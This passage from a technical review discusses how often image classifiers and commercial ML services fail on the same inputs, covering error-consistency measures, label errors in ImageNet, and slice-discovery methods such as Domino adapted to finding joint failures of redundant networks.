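c_exp = (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) + p_A p_B

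and κ is the excess over this figure as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose A fails on 20 of 100 images, B fails on 30, and both fail on 15. Both are then right on 65, so they agree on 65 + 15 = 80 images and c_obs is 0.80. Independent classifiers with the same error rates would agree on 62% of the images (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62), so κ is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

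The numerator of κ is twice the covariance of the two failure indicators, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) also shows. κ equals φ when both classifiers have the same failure rate and is closer to zero otherwise. In this example, φ is 0.49. Like φ, κ can therefore be close to zero even when both classifiers fail on the same rare hard inputs. The two hypothetical pedestrian detectors agree on 96% of images, but their κ is 0.019.

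In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of images on which the second would have to copy the first's result to produce the observed agreement, if their results on the rest were independent. Two networks that each fail on 30% of images and have a κ of 0.7 would thus both fail on 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 23.7% of them.

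This reading does not hold when accuracies differ, because unequal failure rates keep both κ and φ below 1. Small samples also make κ imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images. Sampling error hardly matters with 50,000 photographs, but it does matter in a subset of a few hundred.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks on altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, while κ between networks and people was close to zero in two of three experiments. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the very high κ between networks to biases in their decoders, the last step that turns internal features into a class. It reports a κ of only 0.23 between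 networks on a different set of images. Failures from a shared bias toward certain classes harm a redundant system as much as any others, but an engineer might be able to reduce them without replacing the whole network.

### Thirteen similar models and eleven different ones

Meding and colleagues first compared thirteen variants of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and then eleven models that differed much more, in both architecture and training method. For the eleven, they counted an image as trivial if at least ten models classified it correctly and as impossible if at least ten got it wrong.

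| | 13 variants of ResNet-18 | 11 very different models |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting models allowed | none | one |
| Trivial images | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Impossible images | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| All other images | 37.5% | 42.5% |

Meding and colleagues compare these shares with the binomial pattern that independent models would produce if all images were equally hard. If each of thirteen models failed on 30% of images, which is typical of ResNet-18, all of them would be right on about 1% of images and all would be wrong on one in six million. ImageNet would then probably contain no impossible images, but the researchers found about 7,150.

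Any two of the thirteen variants therefore fail together on at least 14.3% of images. Even a system that succeeded whenever at least one variant was right would still fail on that many. κ between the variants was around 0.7, so a typical pair fails together more often, on roughly the 23.7% of images calculated above.

People could tell trivial from impossible images with 81% accuracy, so testers may be able to sort images into rough difficulty classes before running any network, much as experienced readers could with mammograms. But trivial and impossible images are the two extremes, and the images on which networks disagree could be much harder to sort.

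### Removing the unanimous images

Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated κ, which fell towards zero for many pairs of models. They conclude that the removed images had masked real differences between models, and say that removal alone doesn't explain the fall.

Choosing images by how the models did on them lowers the correlation between their failures. With only two models, removing every image on which both succeed or both fail leaves only images on which exactly one fails. The correlation φ is then −1, no matter how similar the models are.

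A simple calculation gives the size of this effect for more models. Suppose that M models fail independently once the difficulty θ of an image is given, and that θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mean of θ is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12, so before removal φ is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. Every number of failing models from 0 to M is equally likely. After removal, the number K runs from 1 to M − 1, again with equal probabilities. A randomly chosen pair both fail with probability K(K − 1)/[M(M − 1)], which averages (M − 2)/[3(M − 1)]. Each model still fails half the time, so subtracting 1/4 and dividing by 1/4 gives

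φ after removal = (M − 5) / [3(M − 1)]

| Number of models | Dissenting models allowed | φ before removal | φ after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | none | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 11 | none | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 11 | one | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | none | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | none | 0.33 | −1 |

All the models in this calculation find exactly the same images hard, so none of these drops reflects a difference between them.

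Far more real images are trivial or impossible than an even spread of difficulty would produce. Adding images with a θ of exactly 0 or 1 raises φ before removal but doesn't change it afterwards, because removal discards all of them. If 45% of images had a θ of 0, 11% had a θ of 1, and the other 44% had θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, thirteen models would produce the 48.2% and 14.3% that Meding and colleagues found. φ would be 0.67 before removal, close to the κ they measured, and 0.22 after it. The next table repeats the calculation for other distributions of difficulty, each fitted to the observed shares of trivial and impossible images. The models in the table all have the same failure rate, so κ equals φ.

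| Models | Difficulty of images between the extremes | κ before removal | κ after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, no dissent | all have a θ of 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 13, no dissent | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 13, no dissent | smooth U-shape (beta distribution) | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 11, one dissenter | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 11, one dissenter | smooth U-shape (beta distribution) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

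Meding and colleagues report that difficulty is U-shaped. With difficulty distributed that way, removing the images that all thirteen models get right or all get wrong would leave κ at about 0.3. They are therefore right that removal alone doesn't bring κ to zero, but it would account for more than half of a fall from 0.7 to zero. For eleven models, if one is allowed to differ from the rest on the removed images, removal would account for about four fifths of a fall from 0.5 to zero.

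Unequal accuracy can also limit κ once trivial and impossible images are removed. If one model fails on 20% of all images and another on 35%, κ can be as high as 0.63. Without the 46.0% of images that are trivial and the 11.5% that are impossible, the same models fail on 20% and 55% of the remaining images, and κ can't exceed 0.34. A κ near zero on these images is therefore weak evidence that two models use different strategies.

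A tester can choose the images for each pair of models using only the other models' results, so that the pair's own failures don't affect the selection. With thirteen models and evenly spread difficulty, using the other eleven gives a φ of 0.25 instead of 0.22. With four models, using the other two raises φ from −0.11 to 0.20. φ would still be below the original 1/3, because the images left after removal are more alike in difficulty.

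The unanimity doesn't depend on the removal step, and it matters more for redundancy. If each of the thirteen variants fails on 30% of all images, it fails on 42% of those left after removal. A pair with a κ of 0.22 on the remaining images would then fail together on 22.9% of all images. If κ were zero, the pair would still fail together on 20.9%, because every variant fails on the impossible images, which make up 14.3% of the set. If failures were independent over the whole set, the pair would fail together on only 9%.

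### Wrong labels as false joint failures

An image can also look impossible because its label is wrong. If a photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", all the models that correctly recognise the bridge are counted as failing together. Suppose two networks fail independently on 5% of correctly labelled images, and 6% of all images have wrong labels that neither network predicts. Each network appears to fail on 10.7% of images and both on 6.2%, so φ is 0.53 even though the networks are independent.

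In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had people check them. They found 2,916 errors in ImageNet's validation set, about 6% of its images. All eleven models get about 5,750 "impossible" images wrong, so even if every mislabeled image were among them, label errors would account for only about half. In *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty*, an earlier version of their study, Meding and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the main reason these images are impossible.

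Later relabelling found about twice as many errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images and draw a box around each noticeable object. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these new labels to measure how wrong labels accumulate among images that models fail on:

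| Images | Share of the validation set | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models all fail | 10.8% | 41% |
| 66 models all fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Adding models removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones, because another model may well recognise a difficult object but is unlikely to repeat a wrong label. The four-model group is almost the same size as the impossible group of Meding and colleagues. Label errors therefore probably explain around two fifths of the impossible group, which changes how to interpret it, though they don't account for most of it. The same concern applies to test sets built from one model's errors.

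Guo's 61% excludes 59 images on which the annotators were unsure. Counting them all as right or all as wrong keeps the figure between 60% and 63%. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected photographs with the same classes, all 66 models failed on 726 images, 67% of which people judged to be mislabelled.

CIFAR-10 has fewer label errors than ImageNet. Only 0.8% of its test images have a label that most people disagree with, so wrong labels can account for less than a quarter of the 3.5% that two of Jordan's retrained networks both get wrong.

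A wrong label can also hide a joint failure. Guo's figures imply that the ResNet-50 predicted the wrong label on more than a third of the mislabelled images. If a second network predicted the same wrong label for one of these images, the test would score both as correct even though both had misclassified it. Networks can learn such mistakes from a training set with similar errors. Correcting labels may therefore remove some joint failures from the count and add others.

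The new labels are also imperfect. Volkov and colleagues' annotators could see suggestions from models, which may have biased them toward the models' errors. An earlier relabelling differs from theirs on whether the original label is right for 14% of images. Under that earlier relabelling, 69% of the labels in the 66-model group are wrong.

### What correct labels leave

A test with one accepted answer also penalises a model for naming another object in the picture. Among the images that all 66 models got wrong, another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. On 71% of the whole group, at least one model named a class that the annotators had found in the image. All 66 models therefore fail together on at most about 530 images with a decided label under the new labels, or 1.1% of the validation set, compared with 1,892 under the original ones. Only 204 of the images that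 every model got wrong are correctly labelled and show objects of a single class.

Those cases are rare, but they do exist. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every answer from a few leading models that was still marked wrong on a part of ImageNet where several answers can be correct. Nearly half of these answers were actually correct, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. They collected 68 of the worst mistakes into a separate test, on which a good model should be almost perfect.

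Newer models still do badly on images whose labels have been replaced. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.4 and the specialised classifier EVA-02. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 97% on single-class images whose original label they had confirmed, but only from 36% to 46% on the 2,763 single-class images whose label they had replaced, even when measured against the new label. Unless the new labels also contain mistakes, many of these images are therefore difficult as well as mislabelled. For example, both the original annotator and a model may confuse two snake species that non-experts can hardly tell apart.

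Volkov and colleagues describe the errors of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, an image-text model, as uncorrelated. But on images where the two models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 4.7% of the time by the new labels. Two models with independent errors would seldom pick the same wrong class out of a thousand, although they would do so more often when two classes look alike. A tester who treats the models' agreement as proof that an answer is correct would miss all of these errors.

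Shared failures are also common when models answer questions about pictures. Guo tested six vision-language models on 50,000 questions from VQA v2, which has ten human answers to each question. Each model failed on roughly a third of the questions. If their failures were independent, all six would fail together on about 0.14% of the questions, but they did so on 13.4%. On two thirds of these joint failures, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer, so the answer key may be at fault. The remaining joint failures, where at least half had given the official answer, make up about 4.6% of all questions, which is still more than thirty times the 0.14% expected under independence.

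Choosing models from different developers may reduce shared errors somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares the errors of 17 vision-language models and finds an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. It estimates that the 17 models provide about as much information as three independent ones. Like Meding and colleagues' κ, these correlations can partly reflect difficult inputs and faulty answer keys.

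People may also be a less independent check on strong current models than on the networks of 2020. On a test of how observers group the parts of an image, *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the most human-like of the leading models, compared with an average of 0.49 between two people.

Guo also shows that a hard test set becomes easier but remains hard after its labels are checked. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers fail on 5,735 ImageNet images, a group as large as the eleven models' impossible one. Another 36 models that weren't used to select these images get 22% of them right. According to two independent relabellings, 444 of the images show only the class on their label. The same 36 models get 44% of these right, which is double their accuracy on the full group but still less than half.

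## Automated slice discovery applied to joint errors

Counting how many models fail on each image identifies the hard images but not what they have in common. Recorded conditions such as weather or time of day help only if the shared weakness follows one of them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, to detect the condition on X-rays. These classifiers often make mistakes on patients who have no drain. If nobody recorded which X-rays show a drain, sorting the images by age, sex and hospital would probably not reveal the problem. Two networks that had learned this shortcut would tend to miss the same untreated patients.

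Slice discovery algorithms search the data for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes many errors. The algorithms described here analyse one model at a time, so a tester has to adapt them to find inputs on which two channels fail together.

### How Domino finds a slice

Domino needs a trained classifier and a set of labelled inputs that the classifier was not trained on. It first computes an embedding of each input, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar lists. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so the embedding of a bird photograph is close to that of the phrase "a photo of a bird". If an embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino compresses it to 128.

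Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has a share P(j) of the inputs, a normal distribution of embeddings, a probability for each true label and a probability for each prediction. Within a cluster, the model assumes that embedding, label and prediction are independent. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise

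Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

where z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. A small γ gives clusters of similar images that may contain few errors, while a large γ gives clusters with the same kind of error whose images may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a γ of 10, which counts each label and prediction as if the model had observed it ten times. They found that simply adding the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, to the embedding often fails, probably because the other numbers drown it out.

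The model has 25 clusters, many of which contain mostly correct predictions. Domino ranks them by comparing how often each class occurs among a cluster's labels and among its predictions, then adding up the absolute differences. Suppose 90 of the 100 X-rays in a cluster are labelled "collapsed lung" but the classifier predicts it for only 20. The score is 0.7 for that class plus 0.7 for "healthy", or 1.4. Opposite errors can cancel out. If half of a cluster were missed collapsed lungs and half were false alarms, the labels and predictions would have the same distribution, and the score would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. Domino makes this less likely by starting with clusters in which almost all examples share the same combination of label and prediction.

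Finally, Domino describes each top-ranked cluster in words. It averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of cars, this removes what all cars share and leaves what sets these cars apart. Domino then searches a prepared list for the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For ImageNet, the list contained the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

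Spotlight, an earlier algorithm that partly inspired Domino, searches for one region of the embedding space with a high average loss instead of dividing up all the data. It can repeat the search to find other regions. Because it uses only the loss, it can't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. It also needs a minimum region size, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at the recommended 2% of the data. The hard pedestrian images in the running example are 0.1% of all images, so they could make up at most one twentieth of such a region.

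Slice Finder and SliceLine search over combinations of recorded attributes, such as nationality and age group. The slices they find are easy to understand, but neither method can find a weakness that the recorded attributes don't describe.

### How often the algorithms recover known slices

To test a slice discovery algorithm, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they trained a classifier to do badly on a chosen slice by making the slice rare in the training data, mislabeling many of its examples, or creating a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a classifier can have other real weaknesses that the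 benchmark doesn't count. Domino's first description matched the name of the slice, or a synonym, in 35% to 41% of the cases with photographs, depending on the type of slice.

Rare slices were harder to find than the other two types, even though they made up 1% to 10% of a class. For correlation slices in photographs, the much simpler method of grouping inputs by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. A tester with two networks can similarly group the joint failures by true label and the two wrong answers, for example all pedestrians that both networks classified as road signs.

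Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four algorithms on models with one to three planted weaknesses, which they call blind spots. They planted each one by mislabelling every training image of a certain kind. They used synthetic images of coloured shapes, for which they knew all the blind spots, and then photographs. A blind spot in the synthetic images counted as found if the algorithm's slices that lay at least 80% inside it together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

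| Algorithm | Source of the embedding | Blind spots found, synthetic images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | the tested model | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | the tested model | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | another trained model | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed, compresses the tested model's embedding to two numbers, adds the model's confidence and then looks for clusters. Even PlaneSpot missed half of the blind spots in photographs despite the lower thresholds. All four algorithms found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had several, often because they merged two blind spots into one slice. On photographs, they also found narrow blind spots, such as "elephants with people", less often than broad ones, such as "zebras". Both results are discouraging for finding joint errors, because a pair of networks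 has each network's own weaknesses as well as the shared ones, and the shared ones may be rare.

A slice is useful only if people can work out what it shows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. For each slice, a student saw 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

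| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions of algorithmic slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group on which the model does well overall, so a slice can look coherent and still be misleading. Three students saw each slice, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices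 from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A tester should treat the description of any slice, including a slice of joint failures, as a hypothesis to check on new images. The description "cyclists in the rain" may fit every image in a slice of joint failures even if the two networks are no more likely to fail together on cyclists in the rain than on other cyclists.

### Concepts and written hypotheses

More recent methods try to make slices easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It selects the concepts whose values most affect the predictions for misclassified images, then clusters these images by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that matter most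 for membership in it. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, for example, it found a cluster in which the model had mistaken a 3 on the right for a 2.

Konforti and colleagues measured precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the matching true slice. These are the results for bottleneck models whose two stages they trained together:

| Dataset | Known weak groups | CB-SLICE | Domino |
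|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on an unusual background | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | two rare kinds of digit pair | 1.00 | 0.41 |

CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so its clusters don't mix errors with correct predictions. But a tester who wants a slice's failure rate must then count the similar inputs the model gets right. The method also needs concept labels that cover the weakness. If nobody labeled chest drains, it could find a cluster of untreated patients only through other concepts that happen to correlate with them. Two channels trained on the same concept labels would share any mistakes in those labels.

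*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for slices in object detection and segmentation, where one image may contain many objects. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and suggests more from captions of the test images. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition as a slice if errors become more common as the score rises.

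To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images. Three experts studied the errors and defined 21 slices each for detection and segmentation, and annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to them. For detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags objects and searches over combinations of tags. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, which is too many to review.

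Real test data would probably be harder, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for objects outside the defined slices. This removed the scattered errors that an algorithm would normally have to ignore. Used alone, conditions that the language model proposed from general knowledge reached a precision of 0.62, while those drawn from the captions reached only 0.21. The method may therefore be better at confirming weaknesses that an expert would suspect than at finding ones that nobody has thought of.

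Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, where birds on an unusual background are rare, which may explain part of the gap. If so, Domino's performance depends heavily on how common the weak group is in the data it searches.

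### Three things to search for

A tester can adapt these methods to networks A and B in at least three ways. One is to search for slices with many joint failures, using F_A F_B, the product of the two failure indicators. Another is to run an existing algorithm on each network separately and take the union of the slices it finds. The third is to search for the excess,

F_A F_B − p_A(x) p_B(x)

where p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the estimated probabilities that each network fails on an input like x.

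In a hypothetical test set of 50,000 images, each network makes 1,000 errors, 40 of which are joint failures. Weather records identify the images with fog, snow or low sun, but nothing in the metadata identifies pedestrians behind glass, such as people waiting in a bus shelter.

| Slice | Images | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent in the slice | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
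| Fog | 200 | 60 | 60 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Snow | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 10 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pedestrians behind glass | 100 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| All other images | 47,700 | 620 | 620 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 33 | 7 |

A search for joint failures finds fog and glass. Both networks fail on 9% of fog images and 8% of glass images, compared with 0.3% for snow and low sun.

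Together, the separate searches find snow, low sun and fog, because at least one network fails on 30% of the images in each. Each network fails on only 10% of the images with glass, so that slice ranks lower on both lists, and a tester who looks only at the top of each list would miss it. The tester would spend most of their effort on snow and low sun, where the second network is right on almost every image that the first gets wrong.

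A search for more joint failures than independence would predict finds only glass. The two networks fail independently on fog, so the search does not return it, even though fog causes more than twice as many joint failures as glass.

To estimate or reduce risk, a tester should search for joint failures, because these cause harm. The excess over the number expected under independence helps the tester choose a remedy. If the networks failed independently behind glass, total joint failures would fall from 40 to 33, so replacing one network with a more different one might help. In fog the networks already fail independently, so one of them has to become more accurate. For example, halving B's failure rate in fog would prevent about nine joint failures.

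### Why separate searches are not enough

Testers who keep only the slices that appear on both networks' lists still have to count the joint failures, because two networks can be weak in the same slice without failing on the same images. If each network fails on half of a slice's images, they could fail together on anywhere from none to half of the images.

The lists may also differ because of how the search works. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that generate images from text by trying combinations of objects and attributes. Once a model fails on a simple combination, the search skips all the more specific ones that include it. If one model fails on "dog" and another succeeds on "dog" but fails on "jumping dog", their lists would have no entry in common, although both models would probably fail on jumping dogs. The search found about 247,000 failing combinations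 for one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and 440,000 for a more robust one. The more robust model has the longer list partly because fewer of its searches stopped early, so the length of a list doesn't show which model is weaker.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also uses several models but pools their errors. An object can be in the pool even if only one of the five models failed on it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an algorithm finds joint failures. It could if it recorded which models failed on each object.

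When testing object detectors, a tester should record failures for each object rather than each image. Suppose an image shows two pedestrians, and network A misses the one on the left while network B misses the one on the right. Both networks have made an error on this image, but a system that accepts a detection from either would have found both people. Zhang and colleagues found that analysing individual objects also gives better slices. For the condition "faces partially hidden by objects", their precision at 10 was 0.80 when they analysed individual faces and 0.60 when they analysed whole images.

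### Adapting the mixture model

To make Domino search for joint failures, a tester can replace the label and prediction in the mixture model with F_A F_B. The model then looks for clusters of similar images in which the networks usually fail together or usually don't. Domino's ranking compares labels with one network's predictions, so the tester also has to replace it, for example by ranking clusters by their joint failure rate.

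Keeping the label and giving the model both networks' predictions would retain more information, but the model would treat the two predictions as independent within a cluster. To account for the eight joint failures behind glass, it would have to put them in a different cluster from the other images with glass. With a γ of 10, it might even group them with unrelated joint failures from fog. The resulting cluster would have a very high joint failure rate only because the model had sorted images by outcome.

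Searching for the excess is more difficult because nobody knows p_A(x) and p_B(x). A tester could estimate p_A(x) as A's failure rate on the images most similar to x, but the result depends on how many images the tester includes. If the tester includes every image, the estimate is 0.02 everywhere. The expected number of joint failures in fog is then less than one, so almost all 18 appear to be excess, and the search finds nearly the same slices as a search for joint failures. If the tester includes only x itself, the estimate equals F_A and the excess is zero for every image.

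Between these extremes, an error in the estimates can look like dependence. If the tester estimated both failure rates in fog at 20% instead of 30%, the expected number of joint failures would be 8 instead of 18. Fog would then have an apparent excess of 10, more than the real excess of 7 for glass. A search for excess joint failures may therefore pick out slices where the difficulty estimate is poor, even if the networks fail independently there.

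### Forty failures to learn from

Network A makes 1,000 errors on this test set, and network B shares 4% of them, so a search for joint failures has only 40 errors to use. Domino's 25 clusters would contain an average of 1.6 joint errors each, compared with 40 if the search used all of network A's errors. The images with glass make up only 0.2% of the test set, whereas even the rare slices in Domino's benchmark made up at least 1% of a class. The benchmark's success rates may therefore be too optimistic for shared weaknesses like this one.

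If a tester had chosen in advance to examine pedestrians behind glass, eight joint failures in 100 images would be very strong evidence of dependence, because two networks that each fail independently on 10 of the 100 would fail together on eight or more only about once in a hundred million tests. But an algorithm that tries many groups will find some with several joint failures by chance, so its best slice needs to be checked on images it hasn't used.

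The networks' confidence provides more information than the 40 failures alone. Let r_A be the total probability that A assigns to the wrong classes, and r_B the same for B. The product r_A r_B is close to 1 when both networks are confidently wrong, and intermediate when both only just get the image right. Given this product, the algorithm can also learn from images on which both networks nearly failed. This helps only if near misses have the same causes as actual failures, which the tester would have to check.

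Another option is to cluster A's 1,000 errors and count how often B also fails in each cluster. B fails on 1% of A's errors in snow, 30% of those in fog and 80% of those behind glass, so the glass slice would stand out if the algorithm separated it. But that slice contains only 10 of the 1,000 errors, so an algorithm could easily merge it with a larger group.

The best approach is often to use the few known joint failures to find more. A tester can use the embedding to search unlabelled recordings for images similar to the joint failures, label them and run both networks on them. If this search found 1,000 more pedestrians behind glass, about 80 of them would be joint failures, while 1,000 randomly chosen images would contain less than one on average. But the joint failure rate of the retrieved images may not be representative, because the search favours pedestrians who look like those both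 networks already missed.

### When the embedding has the same blind spot

All of these methods depend on an embedding in which images that expose the same weakness lie close together. This dependence is a particular problem for joint failures, because whatever prevents both networks from recognising an object may also affect the embedding.

If the embedding doesn't register the glass and places these images among 5,000 ordinary street scenes, the 8% joint failure rate behind glass falls to about 0.17% in the combined cluster. That is about twice the test-set average but far below the 9% in fog. The cluster's position in any ranking would not reveal the problem.

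Using a network's own features to find slices seems especially risky. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that precision at 10 was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the tested classifier's features than with those from CLIP or a large network trained only on images. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a misleading cue has to represent that cue, so its features can separate images with the cue from those without it. By the same reasoning, two networks' own features may reveal a shortcut they share, but not an object that neither represents.

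Plumb and colleagues found that an outside embedding isn't always better. On their synthetic images, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the tested model's features, found more blind spots than Domino with CLIP. On photographs, Domino did better than Spotlight, and further tests showed that CLIP was part of the reason. They suggest that CLIP suits photographs because it learned from similar images. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate embedding on X-rays and radiologists' reports. In tests with simulated classifier predictions, this embedding reached a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best embedding trained without text. Someone testing models on unusual inputs, such as infrared images, might need to do the same.

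*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) represents each input by how the training examples influenced the model's prediction for it. This could suit two channels that share training data, because the same wrongly labelled examples may cause both to fail, even on images that don't look alike. It would be less useful for channels with separate training data, which have no common set of examples to compare.

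A tester can look for an embedding's blind spots by repeating the search with several embeddings and examining the joint failures that remain outside every slice, but can't prove that there are none. If the algorithm finds only the fog slice, 22 of the 40 joint failures are still unexplained. A person can look at all 22 in a few minutes and would probably notice that eight show someone behind glass.

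## Shared errors of commercial classifiers and language models

An engineer might expect systems from two different companies to make more independent errors than two networks from one laboratory. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to confirm this, but anyone can send the same inputs to several services and count the joint failures.

### Three services for each task

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses HAPI, a record of commercial services' answers from 2020 to 2022. HAPI covers three services for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces (Google, Microsoft and Face++), recognising spoken commands (Google, Microsoft and IBM), and judging whether a text is positive or negative (Google, Amazon and Baidu). The table shows six of the eleven datasets. Its last column is the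 product of the three services' failure rates.

| Dataset | Task | Best service fails | All three fail | All three would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET | emotions in faces | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| FER+ | emotions in faces | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| DIGIT | spoken digits | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| FLUENT | spoken commands | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
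| WAIMAI | Chinese reviews | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

In all eleven datasets, the three services failed together at least roughly three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The ratio was largest where each service was accurate, and exceeded 200 for FLUENT. On most datasets, all three failed on about half of the inputs that the best one got wrong. Even a user who could always tell which answer was right would therefore avoid only about half of the best service's failures by adding the other two.

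### Better services, same joint failures

Toups and colleagues then looked at every case where a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both competitors also failed on 27% of the inputs the service had originally got wrong, but on only 10% of the inputs it corrected.

Amazon's service made 303 fewer errors on WAIMAI in 2021 than in 2020, but the number of reviews that it and both competitors all got wrong did not change. It corrected 78 of these shared errors and newly failed on 78 other reviews that both competitors got wrong.

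Part of this pattern would appear even if a company retrained its network without improving it. An error on an input that most networks get right will probably disappear in the next version, while an error on an input that most networks get wrong will probably return. The corrections would therefore fall mainly on inputs that competitors already get right. The net change in errors matters more for redundancy, and Toups and colleagues report that services made even less progress on joint failures by that measure. When a service got worse, its new errors fell disproportionately on inputs that its competitors already got wrong.

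### Skin tone and second opinions

Toups and colleagues studied 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. Two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, and two dermatologists had classified each lesion as malignant or benign. The researchers divided the photographs into three groups by skin tone. For each group, they compared the rate at which both models failed on the same photograph to the rate expected if the failures were independent.

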